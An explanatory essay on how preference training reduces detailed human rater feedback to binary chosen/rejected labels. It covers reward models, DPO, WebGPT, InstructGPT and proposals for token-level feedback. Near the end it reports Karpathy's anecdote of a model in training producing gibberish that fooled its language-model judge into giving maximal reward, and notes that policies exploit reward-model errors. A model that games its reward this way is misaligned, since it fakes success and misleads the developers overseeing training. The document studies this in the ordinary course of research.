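# Reducing detailed human feedback to a single bit in preference training, and whether the detail would improve the model

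## What raters record and what training keeps

Preference training is a late stage in making an AI chat assistant, in which people compare the assistant's answers and a training procedure then makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Before this stage, developers train a language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time, on a very large body of text and then on example requests with good replies. The usual name for the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of three parts of what developers now call post-training, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. People can recognize a good answer far more easily than they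 can write one, and the book's chapter *Preference Data* gives this as one of the main reasons comparisons work so well.

Raters, the people who compare a model's responses, often record far more than which response is better. They may mark one as slightly better or much better, score each for accuracy and clarity, highlight a false sentence, write down a reason, or correct the text themselves. Most training procedures use only the rater's choice of winner. This reduction is called *binarisation*. It produces a *preference pair*, which is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Researchers disagree about whether learning from the remaining detail would improve the model, and the answer may well differ from one kind of detail to another.

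### From two answers to a trained model

A developer has the model generate two responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the model's word selection is partly random. A rater reads both and picks one. In the formulas below, *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>c</sub>* is the chosen response, and *y<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected one.

The next step is to build a *reward model*, a second network that learns from such judgements to give a response a score. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model and swap its last layer, which predicts the next token, for one that puts out a single number, *r(x, y)*. No rater ever supplied that number, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the chance that a rater prefers one response to another to be the logistic function of the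 difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73 per cent for the higher-scoring response, a two-point lead to 88, and a three-point lead to 95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which carried the approach into modern deep learning, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction.

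Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, this means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower, which makes the adjustment correspondingly larger. The formula uses only the prompt, the two responses, and which one the rater chose, so it leaves out how much better the winner was and what was wrong with the loser.

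Last, the developer uses the reward model to train the *policy*, which is the term for the language model under training. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, trained their policy on the score minus a penalty:

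$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the response under the policy, π<sub>SFT</sub>(*y*|*x*) is its probability under the model before this step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since scores for very different text may be unreliable. The reward model gives one score to the whole response and none to individual sentences. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

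Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known mathematical form, and one can rearrange that form to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is again the model before preference training. The term *Z(x)* is hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt. Substituting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

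$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update in direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. Each training example is still a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text.

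### The kinds of detail a rater can supply

Five kinds of detail recur in the literature. Each gives different information about the same two responses, and a developer can collect any of them without the others.

- *Preference strength* is how much better one response is: "A is slightly better", "A is much better". *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed letting the rater enter any value from 0 to 1, where the usual format stored only 0, 0.5 or 1.
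- An *aspect rating* is a separate score for one quality, for example 2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 5 out of 5 for coherence.
- A *span annotation* is a label on a marked passage. The rater highlights the sentence with the wrong date and tags it "factual error".
- A *written reason* explains the verdict in free text: "B cites a court case that does not exist." *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to improve summaries with only 100 human-written comments.
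- A *correction* is replacement text. The rater changes the wrong date to the right one, or rewrites the answer.

### One record, followed to the end

In an invented example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A is short and says three to four days, if the rice goes into the fridge within two hours of cooking. Response B is friendlier. It says "up to two weeks" in a sealed container, and adds that a spoonful of water and a lid will stop the rice from drying out during reheating.

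The rater gives A a 5 out of 5 for accuracy and a 3 for helpfulness, and gives B a 1 for accuracy and a 5 for helpfulness. In B they highlight "up to two weeks" as a factual error and the tip about water as useful. On a scale of "slightly better", "better" and "much better", they mark A as "better". They leave a comment: "B has the nicer advice, but two weeks could make someone ill. Fix that and B wins." Then they replace "up to two weeks" in B with "three to four days".

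| Step | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Set the free text aside | Highlights, aspect ratings, strength, choice | The comment, with its remark that a repaired B would win, and the correction |
| Treat each response as a whole | Aspect ratings, strength, choice | The place of the error, and the approval of the water tip |
| Average the aspect ratings | A 4, B 3, "A better" | The fact that A won on accuracy and lost on helpfulness |
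| Keep the direction only | A chosen, B rejected | The grade "better" and the one-point gap |

A script may do all of this at once by reading only the column that records the choice. The order of the steps doesn't affect the resulting line of training data, which contains the prompt, A marked as chosen, and B marked as rejected.

A different rater who found both answers accurate but preferred the shorter one would have produced the same line, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the two cases from this pair alone. A DPO update on the pair lowers the probability of B as a whole, so the good tip about water becomes less likely along with the dangerous figure. Other pairs with similar tips in their chosen answers have to offset this. The first rater's most informative remark compares A with a corrected version of B, but once the correction is discarded, the data no longer contains that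 version.

### What the main datasets collected and what entered the loss

The earliest of the well-known studies collected little detail that training could lose. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. Each judgment took three to five seconds. The label gave all its weight to the preferred clip, or half to each clip if they tied. Pairs that the contractor could not compare never entered the database, but the loss used everything else the contractor recorded.

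Raters began recording more than training used when the material they compared became text. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to write a "naive interpretation" of each summary before seeing the original post, to expose ambiguities. The raters then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other, and could explain their answers on the website. The reward-model loss used only the post, the two summaries and which one won, leaving out the interpretations, explanations and confidence ratings.

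The written interpretations could still have improved the model indirectly by making raters choose more carefully, and Stiennon and colleagues did find them helpful for judging summaries. The team also used the confidence values outside the loss. For each rater, they worked out a confidence threshold above which they expected 80 per cent agreement with their own judgement, and they used only labels above it to choose among finished reward models. When they tried the same filter on the training data, they found that the reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Confidence also differs from preference strength, since a rater can be quite certain that one summary is a little better. OpenAI's WebGPT project, which had a much longer annotation procedure, followed the same pattern.

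Raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following general instructions, filled in a more detailed form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they first scored each response individually for overall quality, from 1 to 7, and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. The list of questions changed during the project. The raters then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst.

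OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings, which it split into pairs. A ranking of four responses gave six pairs, and a ranking of nine gave 36. Each pair recorded only which response ranked higher, so a win of first place over last counted exactly as much as a win of first over second. The interface instructions encouraged raters to mark ties when two responses seemed about equally good, but OpenAI dropped the ties in training. It collected the quality scores and yes-or-no answers to evaluate finished models, and used them, for example, to show that InstructGPT made up facts less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.

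Anthropic's dataset of the same year is the clearest case of binarisation by choice. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and marked which was better and how strongly, on what Lambert describes as an eight-point scale. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used the strength ratings only to leave out comparisons at the weakest available level, and treated all the others "as binary and of equal weight".

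In later rounds of the same project, some raters could edit one of the model's replies. When they did, Anthropic replaced the comparison between the two original replies with a new pair, marking the edited reply as chosen and its original as rejected. In the rice example, this would have saved the repaired version of B. The label on such a pair is still binary, but the pair includes text the model did not write, and its two replies differ only where the rater made changes. Edits affected less than 10 per cent of the data from those rounds.

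*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset, is the most extreme case of this reduction. Its rater is an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, so it is evidence of what developers do with detail, not of how well people supply it. The dataset has 63,967 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, gave a rationale for each score, and wrote a separate critique of the response with advice on improving it. Each prompt therefore has 16 scores, 16 rationales and four critiques.

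Two teams then used the data differently. For their own reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspect scores of each response and formed 340,025 pairs from the averages, more than five for each prompt. They used the difference between the averages as a margin in the loss, which preserved preference strength but not the separate aspect scores. They also trained a second model on the critiques to write critiques. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) kept much less of the detail in *Zephyr*, a small chat model from the company Hugging Face. They marked the response with the highest average as chosen, drew one of the remaining three at random as rejected, and discarded the other two. They trained with DPO, which has no margin, so a chosen response with an average of 4.5 counts the same whether the rejected one scored 4.25 or 1.5. They drew the rejected response at random because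 they wanted more diversity and a harder training task than the worst response would have offered.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses this binarised version, with about 61,000 training pairs. Anyone who downloads it gets none of the finer detail in the scores as a training signal, so one team's decision about one model becomes the default for many later experiments.

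Lambert calls binarisation "the most common practice" where raters give scores or graded preferences, and reports that using the size of the score or preference has helped in places but has not become standard. The best-known attempt is the margin loss that Meta adopted for its Llama 2 models and removed for Llama 3. Token-level labels and written feedback have had even less attention; Lambert describes them as giving a richer signal but making collection more complicated. The collection of human preference data is among the least public parts of the pipeline, and by Lambert's account no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The published record covers several influential projects, but what the leading companies do with their raters' comments today is largely unknown.

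### What "one bit" means

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label that can only be "A" or "B" carries at most one bit. The phrase "a single bit" describes only the label.

The reward model receives the label and two complete texts, which may run to hundreds of words. Nobody marks the false sentence in the rice answer, but false sentences should appear more often in rejected responses across tens of thousands of pairs, and a capable network can learn this pattern. The model has to compare many pairs to do *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of a response led the rater to prefer or reject it, because the label doesn't identify that part.

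The reward model outputs continuous scores rather than bits, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If raters split 73 to 27 over pairs of a certain kind, the best-fitting gap is one point, and if they split 95 to 5, it is about three. Disagreement among raters over similar cases can therefore recover some of the preference strength that a single label leaves out.

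A rater can also produce more than one bit in one sitting. A strict ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily: if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing new. The ranking holds about 18.5 bits, since nine items have 362,880 possible orders. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all their overlapping pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

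Ties, finally, give the label a third value where developers keep them. With half the weight on each response, the loss for a pair whose scores differ by *d* becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest at *d* = 0, so a tie pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. A tie can teach a reward model that some visible difference between two answers, such as length or tone, made no difference to the rater. The InstructGPT and Anthropic projects discarded that information before training began.

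## The WebGPT result: a long annotation procedure and one label used

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, is the best-known case in which raters recorded detailed feedback and developers trained on almost none of it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *WebGPT* (2021). The model issued commands to a simple text browser, copied passages from web pages as references, and wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations on all kinds of topics. Raters often knew little about the topic, but the references let them judge an answer without researching it themselves.

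### What the raters did

OpenAI's full procedure for comparing two answers had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on several aspects: unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of claims with different levels of support, and coherence.
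7. Give a final rating of which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For each comparison rating, raters chose from five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". OpenAI encouraged them to use their own judgement in the final rating but gave them a rough order of priorities. Whether the answer contained unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether it addressed the core question. Extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material mattered less.

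A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the 21,548 that OpenAI collected took roughly 3,600 hours. The project's data came from 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them provided around half of it. Nakano and colleagues knew the usual advice to keep labelling tasks quick and repeatable, but they saw no straightforward way to break this one into much simpler parts.

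For most of the project, however, OpenAI required raters to complete every step in only 10 per cent of tasks. In the other 90 per cent, they only had to give the final rating. Towards the end, OpenAI also made the comparisons of coherence and unsupported information compulsory in every task.

### What entered training

The team trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the remaining 5,500 for evaluation. They used only the final rating and merged "much better" into "better", which left three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or they are equal. Ties stayed in the data with half the weight on each answer, so a label could carry up to 1.58 bits rather than one. Nakano and colleagues reported no test of keeping "much better" separate, so their result is not evidence for or against using preference strength.

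They did try to use some of the other annotations, through an *auxiliary loss*. This is an extra training target, which developers add in the hope that learning it will improve the main prediction. In a typical set-up, the reward model gets a second output that predicts, for instance, how well the references support the answer. Mistakes in that prediction add to the total loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

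The weight λ sets how much the extra target counts. Both outputs are computed from the same internal layers, so training pushes those layers to represent support, and the main score can then use that information. In a published account of the experiment only two sentences long, Nakano and colleagues wrote that they were "not able to significantly improve the validation accuracy", meaning the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model picks the answer that the rater preferred. They still considered the idea promising.

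The final rating alone was enough to build a strong system. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model selected one. Raters preferred the selected answer to one written by a human demonstrator 56 per cent of the time, and different raters preferred it to the top-voted Reddit answer 69 per cent of the time.

OpenAI later released 19,578 of the comparisons, each with a score between −1 and 1 that other researchers can use to study the strength of the preference. The release contains no source ratings or marks on claims, so they cannot use it to repeat the auxiliary-loss experiment.

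### Schulman's account

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the four people who led WebGPT, discussed the result in 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. The host, Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, asked why the model could not use the extra feedback and whether there had been too few samples. Schulman called the result "one frustrating finding so far". He said that in WebGPT and some other projects, raters went through a long process for each comparison, and training then used one bit of it. He said that ratings for coherence, factual accuracy and other qualities had helped little. He thought it should be possible to do better, but said that the existing method, which "seems kind of dumb", had been hard to beat.

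Because Schulman mentioned other projects, the finding is harder to dismiss as an accident of WebGPT, though he did not name them or give any figures. He also did not say whether he thought a lack of samples explained the finding. He saw promise in having raters write critiques or edit the responses, and in DeepMind's approach with its Sparrow model, which he described as having people judge one aspect of a response at a time.

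Schulman also said that a comparison "might've taken like half an hour", three times the published average. Both figures could be right if, for example, the tasks that required every step took 30 minutes and made up a tenth of the total, while the others averaged just under eight minutes. But Nakano and colleagues published no such breakdown, and his offhand remark in an interview is weaker evidence than their measured average.

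### How much the failed attempt shows

The optional steps left gaps in the data. If OpenAI spread the fully compulsory tasks evenly, only about 1,600 of the 16,000 training comparisons were certain to have complete annotations. Raters could annotate the rest voluntarily, but nobody has published how often they did. These voluntary annotations may also have been unrepresentative, because raters in a hurry had the most reason to skip annotating answers with many claims, where marks on individual claims would be most informative. Still, 1,600 comparisons contain 3,200 answers, most of them with several claims, so there were probably thousands of labels for the auxiliary loss.

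Nakano and colleagues did not report which annotations they tried to predict, how much weight they gave them, or how much accuracy changed. "Significantly" may refer to a statistical test or may just mean "by much". Their sentence would be consistent with accuracy rising or falling by half a percentage point.

The size of the evaluation set does allow an estimate of what they could have detected. Suppose that the ordinary reward model agreed with the rater on 70 per cent of the 5,500 held-out comparisons. The standard error of that accuracy, which is its typical chance variation, would be

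$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{5500}} \approx 0.0062$$

or 0.62 percentage points. When two reward models face the same comparisons, the difference between them depends only on the cases where exactly one is right. If these make up a share *d* of the total, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/5500). An observed gain has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For the test to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a real gain, that gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

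| Share of comparisons where exactly one model is right | Smallest observed gain that is significant | Real gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 5% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

The top row applies if the two models' errors are unrelated. Two versions of one model with the same preference labels would make many of the same mistakes, so 10 per cent is a more plausible guess, and the test could then have detected a gain of about 1.2 points. That figure is optimistic, because results also vary from one training run to the next and the team may have run the experiment before it had all 5,500 comparisons.

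Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 per cent. If that means percentage points and the trend continues, a gain of 1.2 points would have been as useful as collecting nearly 60 per cent more data, or about 9,000 extra comparisons and 1,500 hours of work. An auxiliary loss that saved half of those hours could easily have looked like a failure. A gain of three points or more would very probably have shown up, so the experiment is reasonable evidence against a large benefit from the version OpenAI tried.

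Disagreement between raters makes small gains even harder to see. Two raters agreed 73 per cent of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement, and raters agreed with the researchers 74 per cent of the time. In a simple model where each rater independently identifies the better answer with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.73 when *p* is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would then match a single rater's labels only 84 per cent of the time, and a real improvement of three percentage points would appear as about two. These figures are rough, because raters are likely to make more of their mistakes on difficult pairs.

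Accuracy on pairs may also have been the wrong measure of whether the auxiliary loss helped. WebGPT's reward model had to pick the best of up to 64 answers. A model better at detecting unsupported claims might do this more reliably while scoring about the same on ordinary pairs. Nakano and colleagues reported no test of whether the auxiliary loss improved this selection.

### Other ways to use the same annotations

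DeepMind used an auxiliary loss in a similar system, GopherCite, which supports its answers with word-for-word quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reports that, in the main data collection, raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better answer. They also had to justify the choice in at least seven words. The reward model learned to predict the choice and, through the auxiliary loss, whether each answer was both plausible and supported. The two losses had equal weight, and neither used the written justifications.

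GopherCite's second target was much simpler than WebGPT's marks on individual claims, and the judgement behind it was part of every comparison. DeepMind's published comparisons cover model size, training method and the number of answers sampled, so they don't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. DeepMind kept the loss, which suggests it did no obvious harm, but the size of any benefit is unknown.

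An auxiliary loss is also an indirect way to use an annotation. The reward model learns to predict the rater's marks from the text, but never receives them as information about why one answer won. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, describes two alternatives. In one, a language model judge reads people's annotations on two reference responses to a prompt and uses them as guidance when comparing new responses to the same prompt. In the other, a reward model that generates text learns from annotations across the whole training set, then judges new responses without seeing any annotations on them. Later researchers have also trained directly on marked passages. WebGPT's result has little bearing on these methods, because OpenAI described trying only the auxiliary loss.

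### Annotations that improve the choice itself

The procedure may have improved WebGPT's reward model even though training didn't use the annotations. OpenAI designed it to make comparisons less ambiguous and reduce errors in the final labels. In the cooked rice example, a rater who skims both answers might choose B for its friendlier advice. A rater who has to look for support for "up to two weeks" would find none, and unsupported information came first in OpenAI's list of priorities. Making the annotation would therefore probably lead that rater to choose A, the correct label.

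This could also help explain why the auxiliary loss added so little. If raters already considered support and relevance when making their final choice, the reward model could learn about both from the ordinary labels, and predicting them separately would be partly redundant. GopherCite's instructions made this connection explicit by requiring raters to prefer an answer if it was the only one that was both plausible and supported.

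Nakano and colleagues argued that checking claims against references improves agreement between raters and that detailed instructions make comparisons more consistent, but they did not publish a comparison of raters working with and without the procedure. For the evaluation against Reddit answers, they hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions. Those contractors judged different pairs of answers, with the citations removed, so the results can't show what the longer procedure contributed.

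OpenAI's records could provide a better test. Raters had to complete every step in a tenth of the tasks and could skip most steps in the rest. If OpenAI chose that tenth at random, higher agreement on those tasks would be evidence that the extra steps improved the final choice. The difference would probably understate the benefit, since some raters will have completed the optional steps anyway. OpenAI has not published this comparison, and the released data does not indicate which steps were compulsory.

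## Three views of what the discarded detail is worth

WebGPT's failed auxiliary loss is compatible with three views of detailed feedback. Some people think the rater's overall choice already gives a reward model nearly all the useful information. Others think the detail is valuable and current training methods waste it. A more cautious view is that its value depends on which detail a developer collects and how training uses it.

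Hardly anyone defends the overall choice on principle. Developers mostly make the case for it implicitly, by using it, and some who binarise, including Schulman, would like to do otherwise. Meta chose binary comparisons when it collected data for Llama 2, but said other schemes were worth considering.

### The overall choice is enough

Developers turned to human preferences because they could not write down what makes an answer good. Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify because of the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". A form with boxes for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness brings part of that problem back, because somebody has to decide which boxes to include. If an answer is condescending or beside the point in a way that no box covers, a rater who only has to choose between answers can still count that against it. OpenAI's revisions to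 its InstructGPT questions suggest that even a careful team does not know at the start what to ask.

A rater who chooses between two answers also decides how much each quality matters for that prompt. In the cooked rice example, the short answer A averaged 4 and the friendly but dangerous answer B averaged 3. If the rater had given A a 1 for helpfulness instead of a 3, both would have averaged 3, even though A was only unhelpful and B could make someone ill. The developer could give accuracy more weight, but a weight that suits food safety would be wrong for a limerick. Raters who choose between answers adjust the weights for each prompt without a written rule.

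A reward model can start with the knowledge of an existing language model. Meta, for example, built its Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints of the chat model for this reason. If a network can already represent the difference between true and false claims, it only has to learn from the comparisons how heavily to penalize false ones. That should take far fewer examples than learning to tell them apart, so detailed labels should matter less as models improve.

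Some anecdotal evidence supports this. One practitioner tried an earlier version of OpenAI's method on tunes in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The results were poor even though the practitioner supplied all the ratings personally. The likely reason seemed to be that the reward model needed too many examples to learn subtle musical preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues had much more success with larger models, the practitioner took this as evidence that reward models could finally learn what raters wanted. But OpenAI had also worked hard to improve its labels between the two projects, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger models.

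Simple labels leave raters time to judge answers to more prompts. Meta chose binary comparisons mainly because they allowed the greatest variety of prompts, and it collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. It also asked how strongly raters preferred the winner, but that takes little extra time. A rater who spends ten minutes annotating one pair could perhaps have compared five pairs on five different topics. New prompts can add kinds of mistakes that were missing from the reward model's training data, which a fuller description of the same two answers can't do.

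Comparisons also work when every available answer is bad. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a pair even if the chosen answer is incorrect, as long as it is better than the alternative. A rater asked to highlight the errors in two very bad answers might have to highlight nearly all of the text.

All of this depends on the reward model generalising well. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on preference strength, argues that without a signal of how strong preferences are, standard RLHF has to learn this entirely from the model's generalisation between comparisons. People who trust the overall choice rely on large models and varied data to make this generalisation good enough.

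### The detail is being wasted

Many complaints about an answer concern only a few words. The rater in the rice example objected to "up to two weeks" and liked much of the rest, yet all of B enters the training data as a losing response. A critic of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project developed this criticism in 2020.

The critic began by arguing that the project combined two almost unrelated ideas. One was to collect preferences and train a reward model to predict them. The other was to use reinforcement learning to train a language model to maximise a score for a whole text, which would work the same way if the score had nothing to do with people. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, but the project needed it because the reward model scored each text as a whole, while the language model generated it one token at a time.

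Stiennon and colleagues had argued that ordinary training on example texts does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a slightly different synonym. The critic agreed but thought the problem needed a different remedy. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, the reader wants the word "Canada" to be less probable at that point. This is a preference about the next token, which is what a language model predicts. The usual procedure reduces that preference to a verdict on the whole text, then has to train further models to recover it.

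The critic proposed letting raters mark the bad tokens, and perhaps the good ones, and training on the marks directly. The simplest loss of this kind would be

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{good}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{bad}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* and *y<sub><t</sub>* is the text before it. Minimising it makes good tokens more probable and bad ones less so. The critic expected that related losses might behave better in training, and there is a clear reason to want one: the second sum has no lower limit, so training could go on reducing the probability of a bad token for ever.

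Another reader doubted that this was a new method. Something still has to convert the marks into training, the reader said, and the result could be described as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one token. (The horizon is the number of steps over which the algorithm shares out credit for a reward.) The critic replied that the rewards would have to change too. In the standard set-up the only reward comes at the end, so shortening the horizon alone would train only the last token, which would take all the credit or blame. The reader came to agree that a short horizon makes sense only if there are rewards along the way, which a rater's marks could provide.

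The critic questioned whether all the parts of OpenAI's method were necessary, not whether it worked. The proposal suits errors like the false capital much better than some others. A summary that leaves out the main point, for example, contains no bad token to mark. Even when the error is local, the mark shows what was wrong but not what would have been right, so making "two" less probable in "up to two weeks" might lead the model to write "up to three weeks".

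Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, made a similar case and built a training method on it. They described the usual reward as sparse. If a response has *T* tokens, then, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward at each token is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

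A response of 200 tokens therefore has 199 rewards of zero and one reward that covers the whole response. Wu and colleagues also drew on earlier research into evaluating generated text, which found that people struggle to compare two outputs reliably when each contains a mixture of faults. If one answer has a wrong date and the other rambles, the rater must decide which fault is worse. Defenders of the overall choice see this weighing as its main strength, but Wu and colleagues see it as a source of unreliable labels and consider questions about particular errors more concrete.

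The paper illustrates the difference with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, which is false, and says the reason is that water has a lower boiling point there. A conventional reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. The finer version gives the first sentence −0.5 for accuracy and the second +0.5, and adds small positive rewards for relevance and completeness. The paper's experiments favoured the finer rewards, but separate accuracy labels cannot capture one flaw in this answer, which is that the second sentence is true but does not support the first.

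It is also not quite right that standard training blames every word equally. Both Stiennon and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that trains an additional network called a value model. After each token, this network predicts the reward that the finished response will get. In the simplest version, a token before the end receives credit equal to the change in that prediction:

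$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the prompt and the text written so far, and *V* is the predicted reward. If the prediction is 1.2 before the words "two weeks" and −0.6 after them, those words together receive −1.8, while harmless sentences nearby receive about zero. A good value model could therefore find the error without a person highlighting it. But it has to learn where to lower its prediction using scores that arrive only at the end, so the credit assignment problem has moved to another network. Some popular algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), leave out the value model to save memory, and commonly give every token in a response the same credit.

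In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this kind of uniform credit to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that reinforcement learning meant "sucking supervision through a straw". He was talking about problems with checkable answers, not about human raters. In his example, a model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and reaches the correct answer in three of them. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including any wrong turns. Karpathy considered this very noisy, though better than earlier imitation methods. He said a person who had solved the problem would go back and work out which parts had gone well.

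Karpathy's complaint also applies to preference training, because a long text again receives a single number. The waste is arguably worse there. An answer key contains only the answer, but a rater who has highlighted a false sentence has already done some of the review that Karpathy finds missing, and the developer discards it.

Patel asked why developers had not rewarded each step. Karpathy answered that nobody had a good automatic way to assign partial credit. He said laboratories were trying to use language models as judges, but a model in training tends to find outputs that fool its judge. In one case he recalled, the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, but the solutions judged perfect started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Human labels only partly avoid this problem, because people can mark only a small fraction of the responses that a policy produces during training.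 A reward model has to predict their marks on the rest, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors sentence by sentence.

Researchers who study preference strength instead attribute the waste to the mathematics of the reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that current methods largely ignore grades such as "slightly better" because the Bradley-Terry model has no systematic way to use them. Developers who want to use the grades have to improvise, for instance by deciding whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. If that is the problem, crude methods may explain the disappointing results so far, and the grades may still be useful.

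*ResponseRank* gives a simple case in which the strength of a preference adds information that the choices lack. Suppose a rater slightly prefers A to B and strongly prefers A to C. The choices alone don't show whether B or C is better, but the grades imply that B is, even though nobody compared the two. If "slightly" corresponds to a gap of one point and "strongly" to three, B leads C by two points and should win 88 per cent of the time. Raters may not need an extra question to convey strength. *ResponseRank* also considers how long they take to answer, on the idea that people decide faster when one option is clearly better.

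### It depends on the detail and on how it enters training

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied feedback on AI-generated images and called the value of fine detail "highly conditional". Detail helped in some of their experiments but not in others. The conditions they describe also apply to text, and they narrow the general dispute about detail to what a developer asks for and what the reward model can do with the answers.

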